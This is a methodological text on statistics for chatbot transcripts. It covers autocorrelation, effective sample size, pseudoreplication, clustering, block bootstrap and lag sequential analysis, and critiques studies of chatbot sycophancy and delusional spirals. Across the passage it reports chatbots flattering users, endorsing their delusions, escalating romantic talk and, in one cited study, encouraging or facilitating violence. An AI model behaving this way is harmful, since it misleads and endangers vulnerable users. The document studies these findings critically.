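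Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, add a second layer of checking. In their main design, two coders label the random sample, and an expert reviews a random subset that favors messages on which they disagreed. The expert must also review some messages on which they agreed, to catch mistakes they share. In their experiments, the typical error was 10% to 17% smaller than with the expert's labels alone, provided the coders' labels contained useful information. Chew and Williams define the true label as the one the expert review would assign, so for a code like "ascribes grand significance", on which informed people often disagree, an estimate can only be as good as the rule the expert applies.

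## Why messages in one conversation are not independent observations

Even a rate computed from perfect labels can look more precise than it is. The usual standard error treats each message as separate evidence of the chatbot's tendency, as if every reply came from a new conversation. But a chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Suppose it tells a user on Monday that their theory of gravity is promising. On Tuesday that sentence is still part of the model's input, and it makes another favorable reply more likely. The user, encouraged, may also stop asking whether the theory is right and start asking where to publish it, which gives the chatbot fewer openings to object. A long run of favorable replies may therefore result from one or two early ones.

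Dependence between messages doesn't matter for a claim about the transcript itself, but it does matter for claims about how the chatbot tends to treat this user, and even more for claims about the model in general.

### Autocorrelation and effective sample size

*Lag-1 autocorrelation* (*r*) is the correlation between a measurement on one message and the same measurement on the one before. For a code that a reply either fits or doesn't fit, *r* is the chance that the code applies after a reply that fits it, minus the chance that it applies after a reply that doesn't. If a chatbot agrees in 84% of the replies that follow an agreeing reply and in 24% of the others, *r* is 0.84 − 0.24 = 0.6, and the chatbot agrees in 60% of replies overall.

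A positive *r* means that agreement comes in streaks, so each new reply partly repeats what the previous one already showed. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. For a first-order process, in which each reply depends directly only on the one before, it is

effective *n* = *n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*).

*Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem* (2008), on experiments in which each dose depends on the response to the last, uses this formula to find the standard error of an average. For 400 replies with *r* = 0.6, the formula gives an effective sample size of 400 × 0.4/1.6 = 100. If 60% of the replies agree with the user, the standard error doubles from √(0.6 × 0.4/400) ≈ 2.4 points to √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 4.9 points, and the 95% interval widens from about 55–65% to about 50–70%.

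| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Effective *n* from 400 replies | Standard error of a 60% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 2.4 points |
| 0.2 | 267 | 3.0 points |
| 0.4 | 171 | 3.7 points |
| 0.6 | 100 | 4.9 points |
| 0.8 | 44 | 7.3 points |
| 0.9 | 21 | 10.7 points |

An analyst can also get the standard error by counting how often the label switches. Let *a* be the chance of switching to agreement after a reply without it, and *b* the chance of switching away after a reply with it. *Reviving the Two-state Markov Chain Approach (Technical Report)* (2015) derives the variance of the rate as

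*ab*(2 − *a* − *b*)/(*n*(*a* + *b*)³).

In the example, *a* is 0.24 and *b* is 0.16, which gives a variance of 0.0024 and the same standard error of 4.9 points.

Neighboring replies are partly redundant, so human coders can save a lot of work by spacing out the replies they label. In a first-order process with *r* = 0.6, replies four apart have a correlation of 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13. If coders label every fourth reply in a conversation of 400, their 100 labels carry about as much information as 77 independent ones. Labeling all 400 would raise that to only 100.

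The formula is too optimistic when the dependence fades slowly. The more general version in *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), a paper on simulations of fluid flow, uses the correlation *r*ₖ between observations *k* steps apart, for every *k*:

effective *n* = *n*/(1 + 2 Σ (1 − *k*/*n*) *r*ₖ).

In a first-order process, *r*ₖ is *r* to the power *k*, and the formula reduces to the simple one for long series. Correlation can fall more slowly if, for example, the user spends long stretches on a grand theory and long stretches on shopping lists. If the correlation is 0.6 between neighboring replies and falls by only 5% with each further step, the 400 replies are worth about 17 independent ones. In a first-order process with the same lag-1 autocorrelation, they would be worth 100.

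Short conversations also tend to produce estimates of *r* that are too low. In Schessl's simulations, which used conversations with a median length of 35 turn pairs, series with a true autocorrelation of 0.95 gave an average estimate of 0.78. Using 0.78 instead of 0.95 in the formula makes the effective sample size almost five times too large.

Both formulas also assume that the series is stationary, meaning that its average and autocorrelation stay the same throughout. The engineers therefore discard the start of a simulation, before the flow has settled. A conversation may never settle, and if agreement rises from the first week to the last, the conversation has no single tendency for an interval to describe.

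### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists use the term *pseudoreplication* for counting dependent observations as if they were independent. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined it as testing for an effect with a measure of error that doesn't suit the hypothesis. In one of his examples, a researcher tests whether leaves decay at different rates at two depths in a lake by sinking eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. The researcher finds a significant difference. This supports a difference between those two spots, but two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

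Extra samples from the same two places make this mistake worse. Hurlbert imagines a field whose two halves differ slightly in beetle density, with averages of 52 and 50. A researcher treats one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, then compares samples from the two halves. With three samples from each half, a standard test wrongly shows an effect 6% of the time. With 30 samples the error rate is 16%, and with 300 it is 88%. If the researcher instead treats small plots chosen at random across the whole field, the error rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

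If an analyst compares one conversation with an older model to one with a newer model, the two will differ at least slightly for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the topic or a lucky first reply. With enough messages, that difference will be statistically significant, and the analyst may credit it to the new model.

Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 48% of the ecological studies he reviewed that used statistical tests. Nobody has an equally solid figure for research on chatbot conversations. Schessl searched automatically for papers that evaluate conversations turn by turn and screened the full text of 256 records. In 208 of these, the search found signs of statistical tests or intervals based on pooled turns. Only ten of the 208 used vocabulary related to dependence, and when Schessl checked those ten by hand, he found two outside papers that dealt with dependence statistically.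 A word search can miss papers that deal with the problem in other terms, so he doesn't treat this as an estimate of how common the mistake is.

Schessl also assessed 30 papers more closely. Twenty contained no tests of this kind. Of the other ten, five pooled turns without correction, four handled the dependence partially and one handled it properly. An earlier version of his paper had said that 26 of about 30 papers failed to correct for dependence, far more than the five, or nine counting partial corrections, in the later audit. The largest uncorrected test in that audit is from SycEval, a 2025 study of sycophancy by Fanous and colleagues, which pooled 15,345 responses.

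Some biologists think that critics take the idea of pseudoreplication too far. In an experiment by David Sloan Wilson and Lee Alan Dugatkin, each of 12 sunfish chose three times between a familiar fish and an unfamiliar one, and picked the familiar fish in 35 of the 36 trials. They treated the trials as 36 independent events. Lombardi and Hurlbert (1996) objected that pseudoreplication often makes p-values too small by several orders of magnitude. They reduced the data to two observations, one for each of the tanks in which the fish had lived:

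| Unit | Observations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 36 | about one in two billion |
| Fish | 12 | 0.0002 |
| Tank | 2 | 0.04 |

(The first p-value is the chance of at least 35 familiar choices in 36 coin tosses.)

In *A reply to Lombardi & Hurlbert*, Wilson and Dugatkin (1996) argue that repeated acts by one animal can be independent, just as repeated tosses of one coin are. If a fish has no preference, its first choice can't bias its second. They add that undercounting independent events is no safer than overcounting them, because it replaces the risk of false positives with the risk of missed effects.

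Their argument holds for some tests of chatbots. If a researcher asks a model 400 unrelated questions, each in a new session with no memory of the others, the 400 replies can count separately as evidence about that set of questions. In one long conversation, however, each reply becomes part of the input for the next. Even a chatbot with no general tendency to agree could agree many times in a row if it happened to agree at the start. Wilson and Dugatkin claim only that at least some of the fish prefer familiar companions. A strong result from a single conversation can likewise show that the model sometimes behaves this way, but not how often it does so with other users.

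### Differences between whole conversations

Autocorrelation describes how much neighboring messages resemble each other, but whole conversations can also differ from one another. Suppose each of a chatbot's replies independently has an 80% chance of agreeing with the user in one conversation and a 40% chance in another. The lag-1 autocorrelation within each conversation is zero, but two replies from the same conversation are still more alike on average than two from different conversations. This is called *clustering*.

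The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures clustering as the share of the total variation that lies between conversations. With an average agreement rate of 60%, an ICC of 0.2 means that the underlying rates of individual conversations have a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 22 percentage points. If each conversation has *m* messages, clustering multiplies the variance of the overall rate by the *design effect*:

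design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC.

Dividing the total number of messages by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The table assumes an ICC of 0.2.

| Conversations | Messages in each | Total messages | Design effect | Effective *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 40.8 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 400.8 | 15.0 |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 4.8 | 125 |

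Making the conversations longer cannot raise the effective sample size above the number of conversations divided by the ICC, which is 3/0.2 = 15 here. Thirty short conversations totaling the same 600 messages have an effective sample size more than eight times that of the three long ones.

The same limit applies when messages are grouped by person. The study by Moore and colleagues has 391,562 messages from 19 people. If a code had an ICC of 0.2 between participants, those messages would give at most as much information as 95 independent ones for a claim about users like them. The figure would be even lower for a pooled rate, because a few participants wrote most of the messages.

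Hurlbert recommends calculating one average per unit and analyzing only those averages. Suppose three conversations have agreement rates of 40%, 60% and 80%. Their standard deviation is 20 points, so the standard error of the average is 20/√3 ≈ 11.5. A 95% interval must extend 4.3 standard errors to each side instead of the usual two, because three values give only a rough estimate of the spread. The result is 60% give or take 50 points, which is too wide to be useful. With ten conversations and the same standard deviation, it would be 60% give or take 14 points.

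A single conversation gives the analyst one rate and no way to estimate how much rates vary between conversations, so no calculation on the transcript can produce an interval for the model in general. Correcting for autocorrelation doesn't solve this, because the 100 effective observations in the earlier example all come from the same conversation. An analyst could use an ICC from another study, and with a value of 0.2 the transcript would be equivalent to at most five independent messages. But the interval would then depend on the assumption that conversations like this one vary as much as those in the other study.

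### What the corrections changed in 202 conversations

Schessl measured how much these problems matter in practice. His corpus has 11,639 turn pairs from 202 conversations that four German-speaking users held with ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude. One user supplied 79.1% of the turn pairs. Schessl calculated 66 measures of the text, such as how far the topic had moved since the previous turn pair. He then tested 113 correlations, each between one measure and one of the LLM coder's three labels, which include one for manipulative replies.

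The measures' average autocorrelation ranged from −0.393 to 0.922. The highest was for a running total, which barely changes from one turn pair to the next. The lowest was for a measure of change since the previous turn pair, which is negative because a jump up usually comes before a drop. The medians for the three labels were 0.35, 0.31 and 0.16.

A correlation involves two series, and its effective sample size depends on both of their autocorrelations, *r*₁ and *r*₂:

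effective *n* = *n*(1 − *r*₁*r*₂)/(1 + *r*₁*r*₂).

The formula uses the product of the two autocorrelations because long streaks in both series can overlap by chance and look like a relationship. If either series has no streaks, the product is zero and no correction is needed. In Schessl's example, a conversation has 30 turn pairs, the measure's autocorrelation is 0.8 and the label's is 0.33. The product is 0.264, so the effective sample size is 30 × 0.736/1.264 ≈ 17. The formula for a single series, which an earlier version of the paper used, would give about three.

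The choice of formula can decide whether a result looks significant. Suppose a conversation has 200 turn pairs with the same autocorrelations, and a correlation of 0.15 between the measure and the label. A standard test gives p = 0.03. The two-series formula gives an effective sample size of about 116 and p ≈ 0.11, while the single-series formula gives an effective sample size of 22 and p ≈ 0.51. The single-series formula is right for a rate, such as the share of replies that agree, but is usually too strict for a correlation.

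Neither formula accounts for differences between whole conversations, so Schessl added a *block bootstrap*. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data, with replacement, and checking how much the result varies. A block bootstrap draws groups of observations instead of single ones. Schessl drew 202 whole conversations at random, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and recalculated the correlation. He repeated this 2,000 times and counted how often the correlation changed sign. Because each conversation stays whole, the method preserves both the order of the messages and the differences between conversations.

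A standard test on the pooled turn pairs, adjusted for the number of tests, found 65 significant correlations. When Schessl required both the two-series formula and the bootstrap to give p < 0.05, 35 remained significant and 30 (46.2%) failed. All 30 failed only on the bootstrap. Differences between conversations probably account for many of these failures. Such differences made up 40.3% of the variation in the manipulation label, whereas an autocorrelation of 0.35 would by itself produce only about 3.5%.

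One measure that failed, a running total of how closely replies tracked prompts, had a correlation of 0.186 with the manipulation label across more than 11,000 turn pairs. The formula still left about 6,260 effective observations, more than enough for significance, but the bootstrap gave p = 0.059. When Schessl subtracted each conversation's own averages from both series, the correlation fell to 0.024. The measure was higher in conversations with more manipulation, but it barely helped identify which replies within a conversation were manipulative. The same subtraction shrank 19 of the 35 surviving correlations by more than half and reversed the direction of two others.

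### Real effects among the failures

A correlation that fails the stricter test may still be real, so the 46.2% is not an estimate of how many findings are false. To examine false positives, Schessl kept the lengths of the 202 conversations and simulated measures and labels with no relationship between them. A good test at the 5% level should give a significant result on such data about 5% of the time.

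| Test | False positives in the simulations |
|---|---|
| Pooled test, one series without autocorrelation | 5–6% |
| Pooled test, label autocorrelation of 0.35 | up to 20% |
| Pooled test, strongest autocorrelation in both series | 71% |
| Two-series formula alone | up to 52% |
| Formula and bootstrap together | 4–6% |

The stricter test sometimes misses weak correlations. When Schessl put a true correlation of 0.10 into the data, the test detected it at least 95% of the time in 10 of 12 settings. When the true correlation was 0.05 and both series were strongly autocorrelated, the test detected it only 28% of the time. Some of the 30 correlations that failed the test in the real data could therefore be small but real.

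Schessl also tested whether the findings replicated, using 50 conversations he had set aside before their labeling began. Of these, 36 were entirely unseen. In the 152 conversations outside this set, 35 correlations passed the stricter test (by coincidence the same number as in the full corpus) and 21 passed only the pooled one. In the 36 unseen conversations, 10 of the 35 replicated (28.6%), compared with two of the 21 (9.5%). The stricter test picked out the more reliable findings. Many of the 25 that did not replicate may have failed because the sample was smaller, since 32 of the 35 kept their direction.

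Schessl decided how to handle missing values at the start of conversations after seeing the first replication results, so this was not a clean test. Leaving those values as the software had computed them lowers the share of failures in the full corpus from 46.2% to 36.1%. The unseen conversations confirmed two of his six preregistered predictions.

The small number of users is a bigger limitation. When Schessl left out one user at a time, the share of failures ranged from 43.3% to 67.5%, compared with a slightly different baseline of 47.8%. Eight of the 35 surviving correlations changed direction in at least one of these runs. Carry-over between the LLM coder's labels may also have increased their autocorrelation. His corpus is good evidence that pooled tests can badly overstate statistical significance, but it doesn't justify applying the 46% figure to other studies.

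Schessl's own results from other conversations support that caution. He ran the same procedure on three public collections of conversations between people, in which human coders had labeled features such as emotion or whether an utterance was a question:

| Collection | Conversations | Significant in pooled test | Failed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 2,000 | 23 | 0% |
| MELD | 1,015 | 11 | 0% |
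| Switchboard (telephone calls) | 1,150 | 19 | 5.3% |

The labels in these collections hardly came in streaks. Their average autocorrelations ranged from about −0.35 to 0.03, because a question, for example, seldom follows another question. Each collection also has at least a thousand conversations, so a correlation can remain significant even if its interval widens considerably, which an analyst with one conversation can't count on.

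A fourth collection, AnnoMI, contains transcripts of 119 videos that demonstrate a style of counseling. Schessl calculated intervals for 24 correlations twice, once by resampling single utterances and once by resampling whole videos. The second set was wider by a median factor of 1.725. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so this is like having about a third as many utterances. The factor ranged from 0.99 for a measure of change to 4.0 for a running total. Only 17 of the 24 video-level intervals excluded zero, compared with 22 of the utterance-level ones.

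Simple measures such as utterance length had almost no autocorrelation in AnnoMI, yet their intervals still widened by factors of 1.3 to 1.9. Low autocorrelation within a conversation therefore does not guarantee that the messages are independent. An analyst should calculate autocorrelation for each code, since agreement may come in long streaks while jokes do not. If there are several conversations, the analyst should also report how much the rates differ between them.

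### Resampling blocks within one conversation

A single series can still support conclusions about itself. Doctors sometimes run "N-of-1" trials, in which one patient alternates between treatments. *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation* (2019) adapts the ordinary t-test to such data by assuming first-order autocorrelation and using an effective sample size. A significant result can suggest that a drug helps this patient, but not that it would help others. Similarly, conclusions from a single chatbot transcript apply to that user and that model.

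The block bootstrap can also estimate the standard error from one conversation, without assuming that the dependence is first-order. The analyst cuts 400 replies into 20 consecutive blocks of 20, draws 20 blocks at random with replacement and calculates the agreement rate in the drawn blocks. The analyst repeats the draw 2,000 times, and the standard deviation of the resulting rates is the standard error. The method accounts for streaks inside a block because they stay intact.

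The estimated standard error depends on the length of the blocks. In the earlier example, where the correct standard error is 4.9 points, resampling single replies gives 2.4, blocks of five typically give about 3.9, and blocks of 20 about 4.5. Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence but leave fewer blocks to draw from, and blocks of 100 would leave only four, too few for a reliable estimate. The analyst should try several lengths and report how the interval changes. If it keeps widening as the blocks get longer, the conversation probably has slow shifts that no block length can capture well.

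Even with well-chosen blocks, the interval describes only the course that this conversation took. Suppose a chatbot's first reply to a user's theory is favorable half the time. It agrees in 80% of its later replies after a favorable start and 40% after a critical one. The average over possible conversations is therefore 60%, but a transcript with a favorable start will have a rate near 80% in every long block. With 400 otherwise independent replies, the 95% interval would run from about 76% to 84% and miss the 60% average. The analyst would have to restart the conversation several times to discover this, because no block in the transcript contains a critical start.

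Block resampling also can't represent other users or topics, since every resample consists of the same person's messages. Schessl had a similar problem because his 202 conversations came from only four users. When he resampled the users instead of the conversations, 26 of the 67 correlations that were significant before any adjustment remained significant. He calls this a coarse check, not a test for a wider population.

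Hurlbert advises ecologists who have only one affected site and one comparison site to leave out significance tests and publish graphs and tables that show the averages and how much the data vary. He praises two experiments that did this, the clearing of a forest at Hubbard Brook and the fertilization of whole lakes in Canada. Neither had replicates and both used almost no statistical tests, but he considers their effects convincingly demonstrated. A similar presentation for a chatbot transcript would be a graph of the agreement rate for each day, with the number of replies behind each point.

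## Claims that one behavior triggers another or grows over time

Dependence between messages makes a rate less certain, but some claims are about the dependence itself, such as the claim that a chatbot's flattery made a user more grandiose. For such questions, Bakeman and Gottman (2009) write in *Issues in sequential analysis*, dependence in the data is what they are trying to study rather than a problem. Psychologists who observe couples, families and therapy sessions have a standard method for studying this kind of dependence.

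### Comparing what follows with what happens anyway

*Lag sequential analysis* compares how often behavior Y follows behavior X with how often Y occurs overall. The University of Oregon's *Lecture Plan*, a set of teaching notes on research with couples, uses the example of whether a husband is more likely than usual to be positive just after his wife has been negative. To answer this, the researcher needs the husband's base rate of positive behavior as well as his responses to her negative remarks.

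Suppose a chatbot praises the user in 25% of its replies overall and in 40 of the 100 replies that come right after the user expresses self-doubt. If self-doubt made no difference, about 25 of those 100 replies would contain praise, with a standard error of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3. The observed 40 is about 3.5 standard errors higher. *Sequential Analyses of Therapist-Client Interaction During Change Events* used scores like this one to test how therapists' behavior, including their tone of voice, affected their clients.

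The "lag" is the number of steps between the two behaviors. An analyst can look only at the next message, or count Y anywhere in a window of several messages. Lloyd, Yoder and colleagues compared both approaches on simulated data in *The Relative Accuracy and Interpretability of Five Sequential Analysis Methods*. An analyst who uses a window needs the base rate for windows of the same length. If 25% of replies contain praise, three independent replies will include at least one with praise 58% of the time, so finding praise in 58% of such windows is not evidence of a trigger.

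The psychologist Clara Hill brought this kind of analysis to single cases of psychotherapy in *Therapist Techniques and Client Outcomes* (1989), which studied eight women who each had 12 to 20 sessions with an experienced therapist. Her team divided the therapists' speech into grammatical sentences, and three judges sorted each sentence into one of nine categories, such as question, interpretation or approval (average kappa 0.67). After each session, the client watched the recording and noted her reaction to each thing the therapist had said. Hill then tested each case separately to see whether certain categories systematically led to certain reactions.

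Across the eight cases, the type of response explained only about 1% of the variation in immediate outcomes. Differences between clients explained 36% of the variation in how helpful clients rated the therapist's remarks. What worked in one case often did not work in another, so it makes sense to analyze each conversation separately before pooling. Hill also warned that clients sometimes react only after they have had time to think. A chatbot user may likewise come to believe a claim overnight, and an analysis of the next few messages would miss the connection.

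### How a change of topic imitates a trigger

A behavior can follow another far more often than its base rate without being a response to it. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 turn pairs, with the first half mostly about a business plan and the second half mostly about consciousness. X is the user mentioning a cosmic mission, and Y is the chatbot claiming to be sentient in its reply. X and Y each occur in 10% of turn pairs in the first half and 80% in the second, and they are independent within each half.

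| | First half | Second half | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both X and Y | 5 | 320 | 325 |
| X only | 45 | 80 | 125 |
| Y only | 45 | 80 | 125 |
| Neither | 405 | 20 | 425 |
| Rate of Y with X | 10% | 80% | 72% |
| Rate of Y without X | 10% | 80% | 23% |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 1 | 8.8 |

The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an *odds ratio* is one set of odds divided by another. Over the whole conversation, the odds of a sentience claim are almost nine times as high when the user has just mentioned the mission. But the mention has no effect on the reply within either half of the conversation. The overall association arises because both mentions of the mission and sentience claims became common when the topic changed.

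Bakeman and Gottman describe a significance test that compares a model in which the behaviors are independent with one in which they are not. For the whole conversation, the test statistic is about 255, well above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. This correctly shows that X and Y go together, but it doesn't show why.

The simplest repair is to compare turn pairs only with others from the same stretch of conversation. In the example, this gives an odds ratio of 1 in both halves. Another repair is to keep the user's codes in place, randomly reorder the chatbot's codes many times, and count how often X and Y coincide in each shuffled version. Shuffling across the whole conversation gives about 203 on average, so the observed 325 looks far above chance. Shuffling only within each half gives 325 on average, usually between 317 and 333, so the observed number matches what the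 topics alone would produce.

When a conversation changes gradually, as real ones often do, two stretches are not enough. If the rates of X and Y both rise steadily from 10% to 80%, the odds ratio for the whole conversation is about 2.0. Splitting the conversation into halves lowers it to between 1.2 and 1.3, and splitting it into ten equal stretches lowers it to 1.03 or less. But the stretches can't be too short, because each needs some turn pairs with X and some without. The analyst should set the boundaries by message count or by topic, without looking at where X and Y coincide.

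This repair can also remove a real effect. If the user's first mention of a cosmic mission turned the conversation to consciousness, it led to the later sentience claims. A comparison within stretches will miss this effect because it tests only whether X makes Y more likely in the short run.

Streaks in one party's behavior can also make the other party seem to trigger it. Suppose a chatbot's reply is romantic 90% of the time if its previous reply was romantic and 5% of the time otherwise, whatever the user writes. The user's messages are romantic 70% of the time after a romantic reply and 5% of the time after any other. The chatbot will then be romantic in 79% of its replies to romantic messages and only 17% of its replies to others. The user seems to influence the chatbot, although the influence runs only from the chatbot to the user. To detect this, the analyst has to compare chatbot replies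 that came after the same kind of previous chatbot reply, romantic or not.

### Who influences whom in a delusional conversation

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) account for these streaks. They used nearly the same logs from 19 people as the study of delusional spirals, and an LLM coder marked each message that endorsed a delusion. Their statistical model uses both parties' earlier messages to predict whether the next one will endorse a delusion. In the model, each delusional message raises the odds of later ones, and this effect fades at a rate they estimate from the data.

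The model allows four kinds of influence: user on chatbot, chatbot on user, and each party on itself. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user made the model fit the data much worse (a test statistic of 2,988). The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but halved in less than half a chatbot message. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average, roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion.

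This is better evidence than a comparison with base rates, but a change of topic can still look like influence. In the invented conversation about the cosmic mission, suppose the user has just mentioned the mission. The next user message will mention it again 79% of the time if the chatbot's reply claimed sentience, and 55% of the time if it did not. The reply has no effect on the user, but sentience claims are more common in the half of the conversation where the user mentions the mission more often. The model reduces this problem by using more of the history than this example does, but it gives much less weight to older messages and has no separate measure of topic. A long stretch on a delusional topic could therefore make the chatbot appear to influence itself.

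Coding errors could inflate the apparent influence. Because the LLM coder saw earlier messages as context, a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made the coder more likely to label the user's next message as delusional. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the labels are correct. They also explain that their method, *Granger causality*, shows only that one series helps predict another, and that something unobserved may drive both. An experiment would settle the matter, but they consider it unethical to induce long delusional episodes in people. Their results fit a feedback loop between user and chatbot well, but their estimates of how much each contributes are much less certain.

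### "7.4x more likely"

Moore and colleagues report that after a user expresses romantic interest, the chatbot is "7.4x more likely" to do so in the next three messages. Their chart's caption identifies this number as an odds ratio. Using the researchers' formula with a pooled rate of about 21.5%, the baseline chance of at least one romantic chatbot message in three is about 52%. The 7.4 can't be a ratio of probabilities, because 7.4 times 52% is far more than 100%. An odds ratio of 7.4 implies that the chance rose from about 52% to about 89%, making the chatbot 1.7 times as likely to express romantic interest.

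The baseline comes from all 19 people's logs, including many conversations without romance. Suppose 30% of all the chatbots' replies belong to romantic role-play, where 67% of replies are romantic no matter what the user has just written, and 2% of replies elsewhere are romantic. The overall rate is then 21.5%, as in the real data. If users express romantic interest only during role-play, the next three messages will usually include two replies, and at least one of these will be romantic 1 − 0.33² ≈ 89% of the time. The odds ratio is about 7.7, even though the user's romantic messages have no effect on the chatbot's replies.

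The real chatbots probably did respond to such messages, and the calculation even understates the association in some ways. For example, the baseline allows three chances to be romantic, but a window that starts after a user message normally contains only two replies. Still, the 7.4 combines any response to the user with the difference between romantic conversations and all others. It would be better to compare replies to romantic and unromantic messages within the same conversation, preferably within the same stretch of it.

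Another result in the same chart supports this reading. After a user expresses romantic interest, the odds that the user will express a delusion in the next three messages are 0.4 times the baseline. It is more likely that participants tended to express romantic interest and delusions in different conversations, or that different participants expressed them, than that romance protects users from delusions.

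Some results about sequences need no baseline, because they describe how the chatbot handled a particular situation. After the 82 user messages that expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%. (One passage in the study puts encouragement at 17%, probably a mix-up of the two figures.) A third would be alarming even if the chatbot encouraged violence just as often at other times. The main weakness of this result is the coding, since human coders in the team's validation test confirmed only three of the ten messages that the LLM had marked as facilitating violence.

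### Do romantic messages prolong conversations?

Moore and colleagues also found that after a message expressing romantic interest, conversations continued more than twice as long as after other messages. They fitted a regression for each code:

log(messages remaining) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (code present) + *b*₂ × (relative position) + error.

The relative position is the fraction of the conversation already completed, and the exponential of *b*₁ is the ratio of remaining lengths. The regression tests whether romantic *messages* are more common in long conversations. Comparing conversations that contain romance with those that don't would be a mistake, because a long conversation has more room for at least one romantic message. Conversations with romance would therefore be longer on average even if romance had no connection with length.

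However, the regression doesn't isolate what happens after the message. At the same relative position, a conversation with more messages remaining is also longer overall. Halfway through, for example, 100 messages remain in a conversation of 200, and 50 remain in a conversation of 100. The finding is therefore that romantic messages tend to occur in longer conversations. Romance may keep people talking, people may become romantic after talking for a long time, or some people may both talk longer and send more romantic messages.

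The last possibility is serious because the heavier users received a disproportionate share of the romantic messages. The regression compares messages from different people without adjusting for who wrote them. It also gives every message equal weight, so the longest conversation counts as much as 362 conversations of median length.

To allow for similarity among one person's messages, the researchers calculated standard errors *clustered* by participant. This is much better than treating the messages as independent, but the usual formula needs many clusters of similar size, and intervals tend to be too narrow when clusters are few or unequal. This study has 19 participants, one of whom supplied 31% of the messages. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares shows that the messages are as concentrated as if six or seven people had contributed equally. Clustering also changes only the width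 of the interval, so if heavy users are more romantic for some other reason, the estimate is just as misleading.

A better test would take all of one person's conversations that reached 20 messages and compare how many more messages followed when romantic interest had appeared in the first 20 and when it had not. This measures the behavior before the outcome and compares each user only with themselves. It still couldn't rule out that the user was lonelier on some evenings, and therefore both more romantic and more talkative.

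Moore and colleagues are mostly cautious about cause. They write in the abstract that such topics could promote over-engagement or result from it, and they call for research that can establish causes. But in the conclusion they write that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations", which the regression cannot establish.

### Does the behavior escalate?

In many accounts of harmful conversations, the chatbot became more flattering, more intimate or more delusional over time. The record may well show an increase, but it is harder to establish that the increase reflects a lasting change, because a series with strong autocorrelation drifts up and down even when nothing has changed. A lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.6, for example, doubles the standard error. An ordinary test at the 5% level that compares the two halves of a long conversation will then give a significant difference about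 a third of the time, even if the chatbot's tendency is constant.

The way people find transcripts makes this worse. If flattery drifts at random within each of many conversations, about as many will end with high flattery as with low. But if high flattery makes a crisis more likely, and journalists and lawyers hear only about conversations that ended in one, the transcripts they read will mostly show flattery increasing.

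Choosing the turning point by eye exaggerates the change further. Suppose a chatbot's daily rates of agreement over 12 days are as follows:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (%) | 58 | 64 | 61 | 55 | 50 | 52 | 66 | 70 | 63 | 57 | 60 | 64 |

Average agreement was 61% over the first three days and 60% over the last three. But it rose 14 points in between, from 52% over days 4–6 to 66% over days 7–9, so someone looking for the moment when things changed will probably choose the night after day 6. The jump looks large because the analyst placed the cut between a low run and a high one.

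A statistical test has to allow for this search. With independent observations and a cut fixed in advance, a difference of about two standard errors is significant at the 5% level. If the analyst picks the best cut from the middle 70% of a long series, the difference has to be about three standard errors. If the observations are autocorrelated, the standard errors themselves must also be larger.

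Researchers who study one person at a time have long judged such changes by looking at graphs. In *Machine learning to analyze single‐case graphs*, Lanovaz and Hranchuk (2021) tested how well this works by asking five behavior analysts with doctorates to judge 1,024 graphs, each showing a behavior before and after an intervention. The graphs were simulated, so the researchers knew which ones contained a true effect. Pairs of analysts agreed on 75% of the graphs on average, ranging from 59% to 86%.

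The experts judged between 63% and 74% of the graphs correctly. Since 640 of the graphs contained an effect, answering "yes" every time would have been right for 62.5% of them. The expert who detected the most true effects also raised the most false alarms, and the one with the fewest false alarms missed the most effects. The graphs had only 8 to 15 points, so people may do better with a long transcript. But the simulated autocorrelation was never above 0.2, and it can be much higher in chatbot conversations.

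People have trouble distinguishing a real trend from a run of autocorrelated errors, and even statistical models struggle to estimate both from a short series, according to Natesan Batley, Nandakumar and colleagues (2021) in *Comparing the Bayesian Unknown Change-Point Model and Simulation Modeling Analysis*. They recommend using a statistical model alongside the graph. Their model calculates the probability that the change happened at each possible time, while allowing for autocorrelation.

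This approach would be useful for a transcript with an outside date to compare with, such as the day the company updated its model. The analyst would give the program the daily rates without the update date. If the program places the change on the day of the update with high probability, that is good evidence of a connection. If the probability is spread over three weeks, the data do not support a claim that the behavior changed on a particular evening. The basic version assumes a single jump between two steady levels, so it would describe a gradual rise badly.

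Researchers often neglect these problems in published studies, even in medicine. *Evidence and reporting standards in N-of-1 medical studies* (Natesan Batley, McClure and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 115 studies that tested treatments on individual patients. About 84% left autocorrelation out of their analysis. Only four met all the evidence standards used in the review, mainly because most studies did not have a second observer check enough of the measurements. About 40% also made fewer than three attempts to show the effect at different times.

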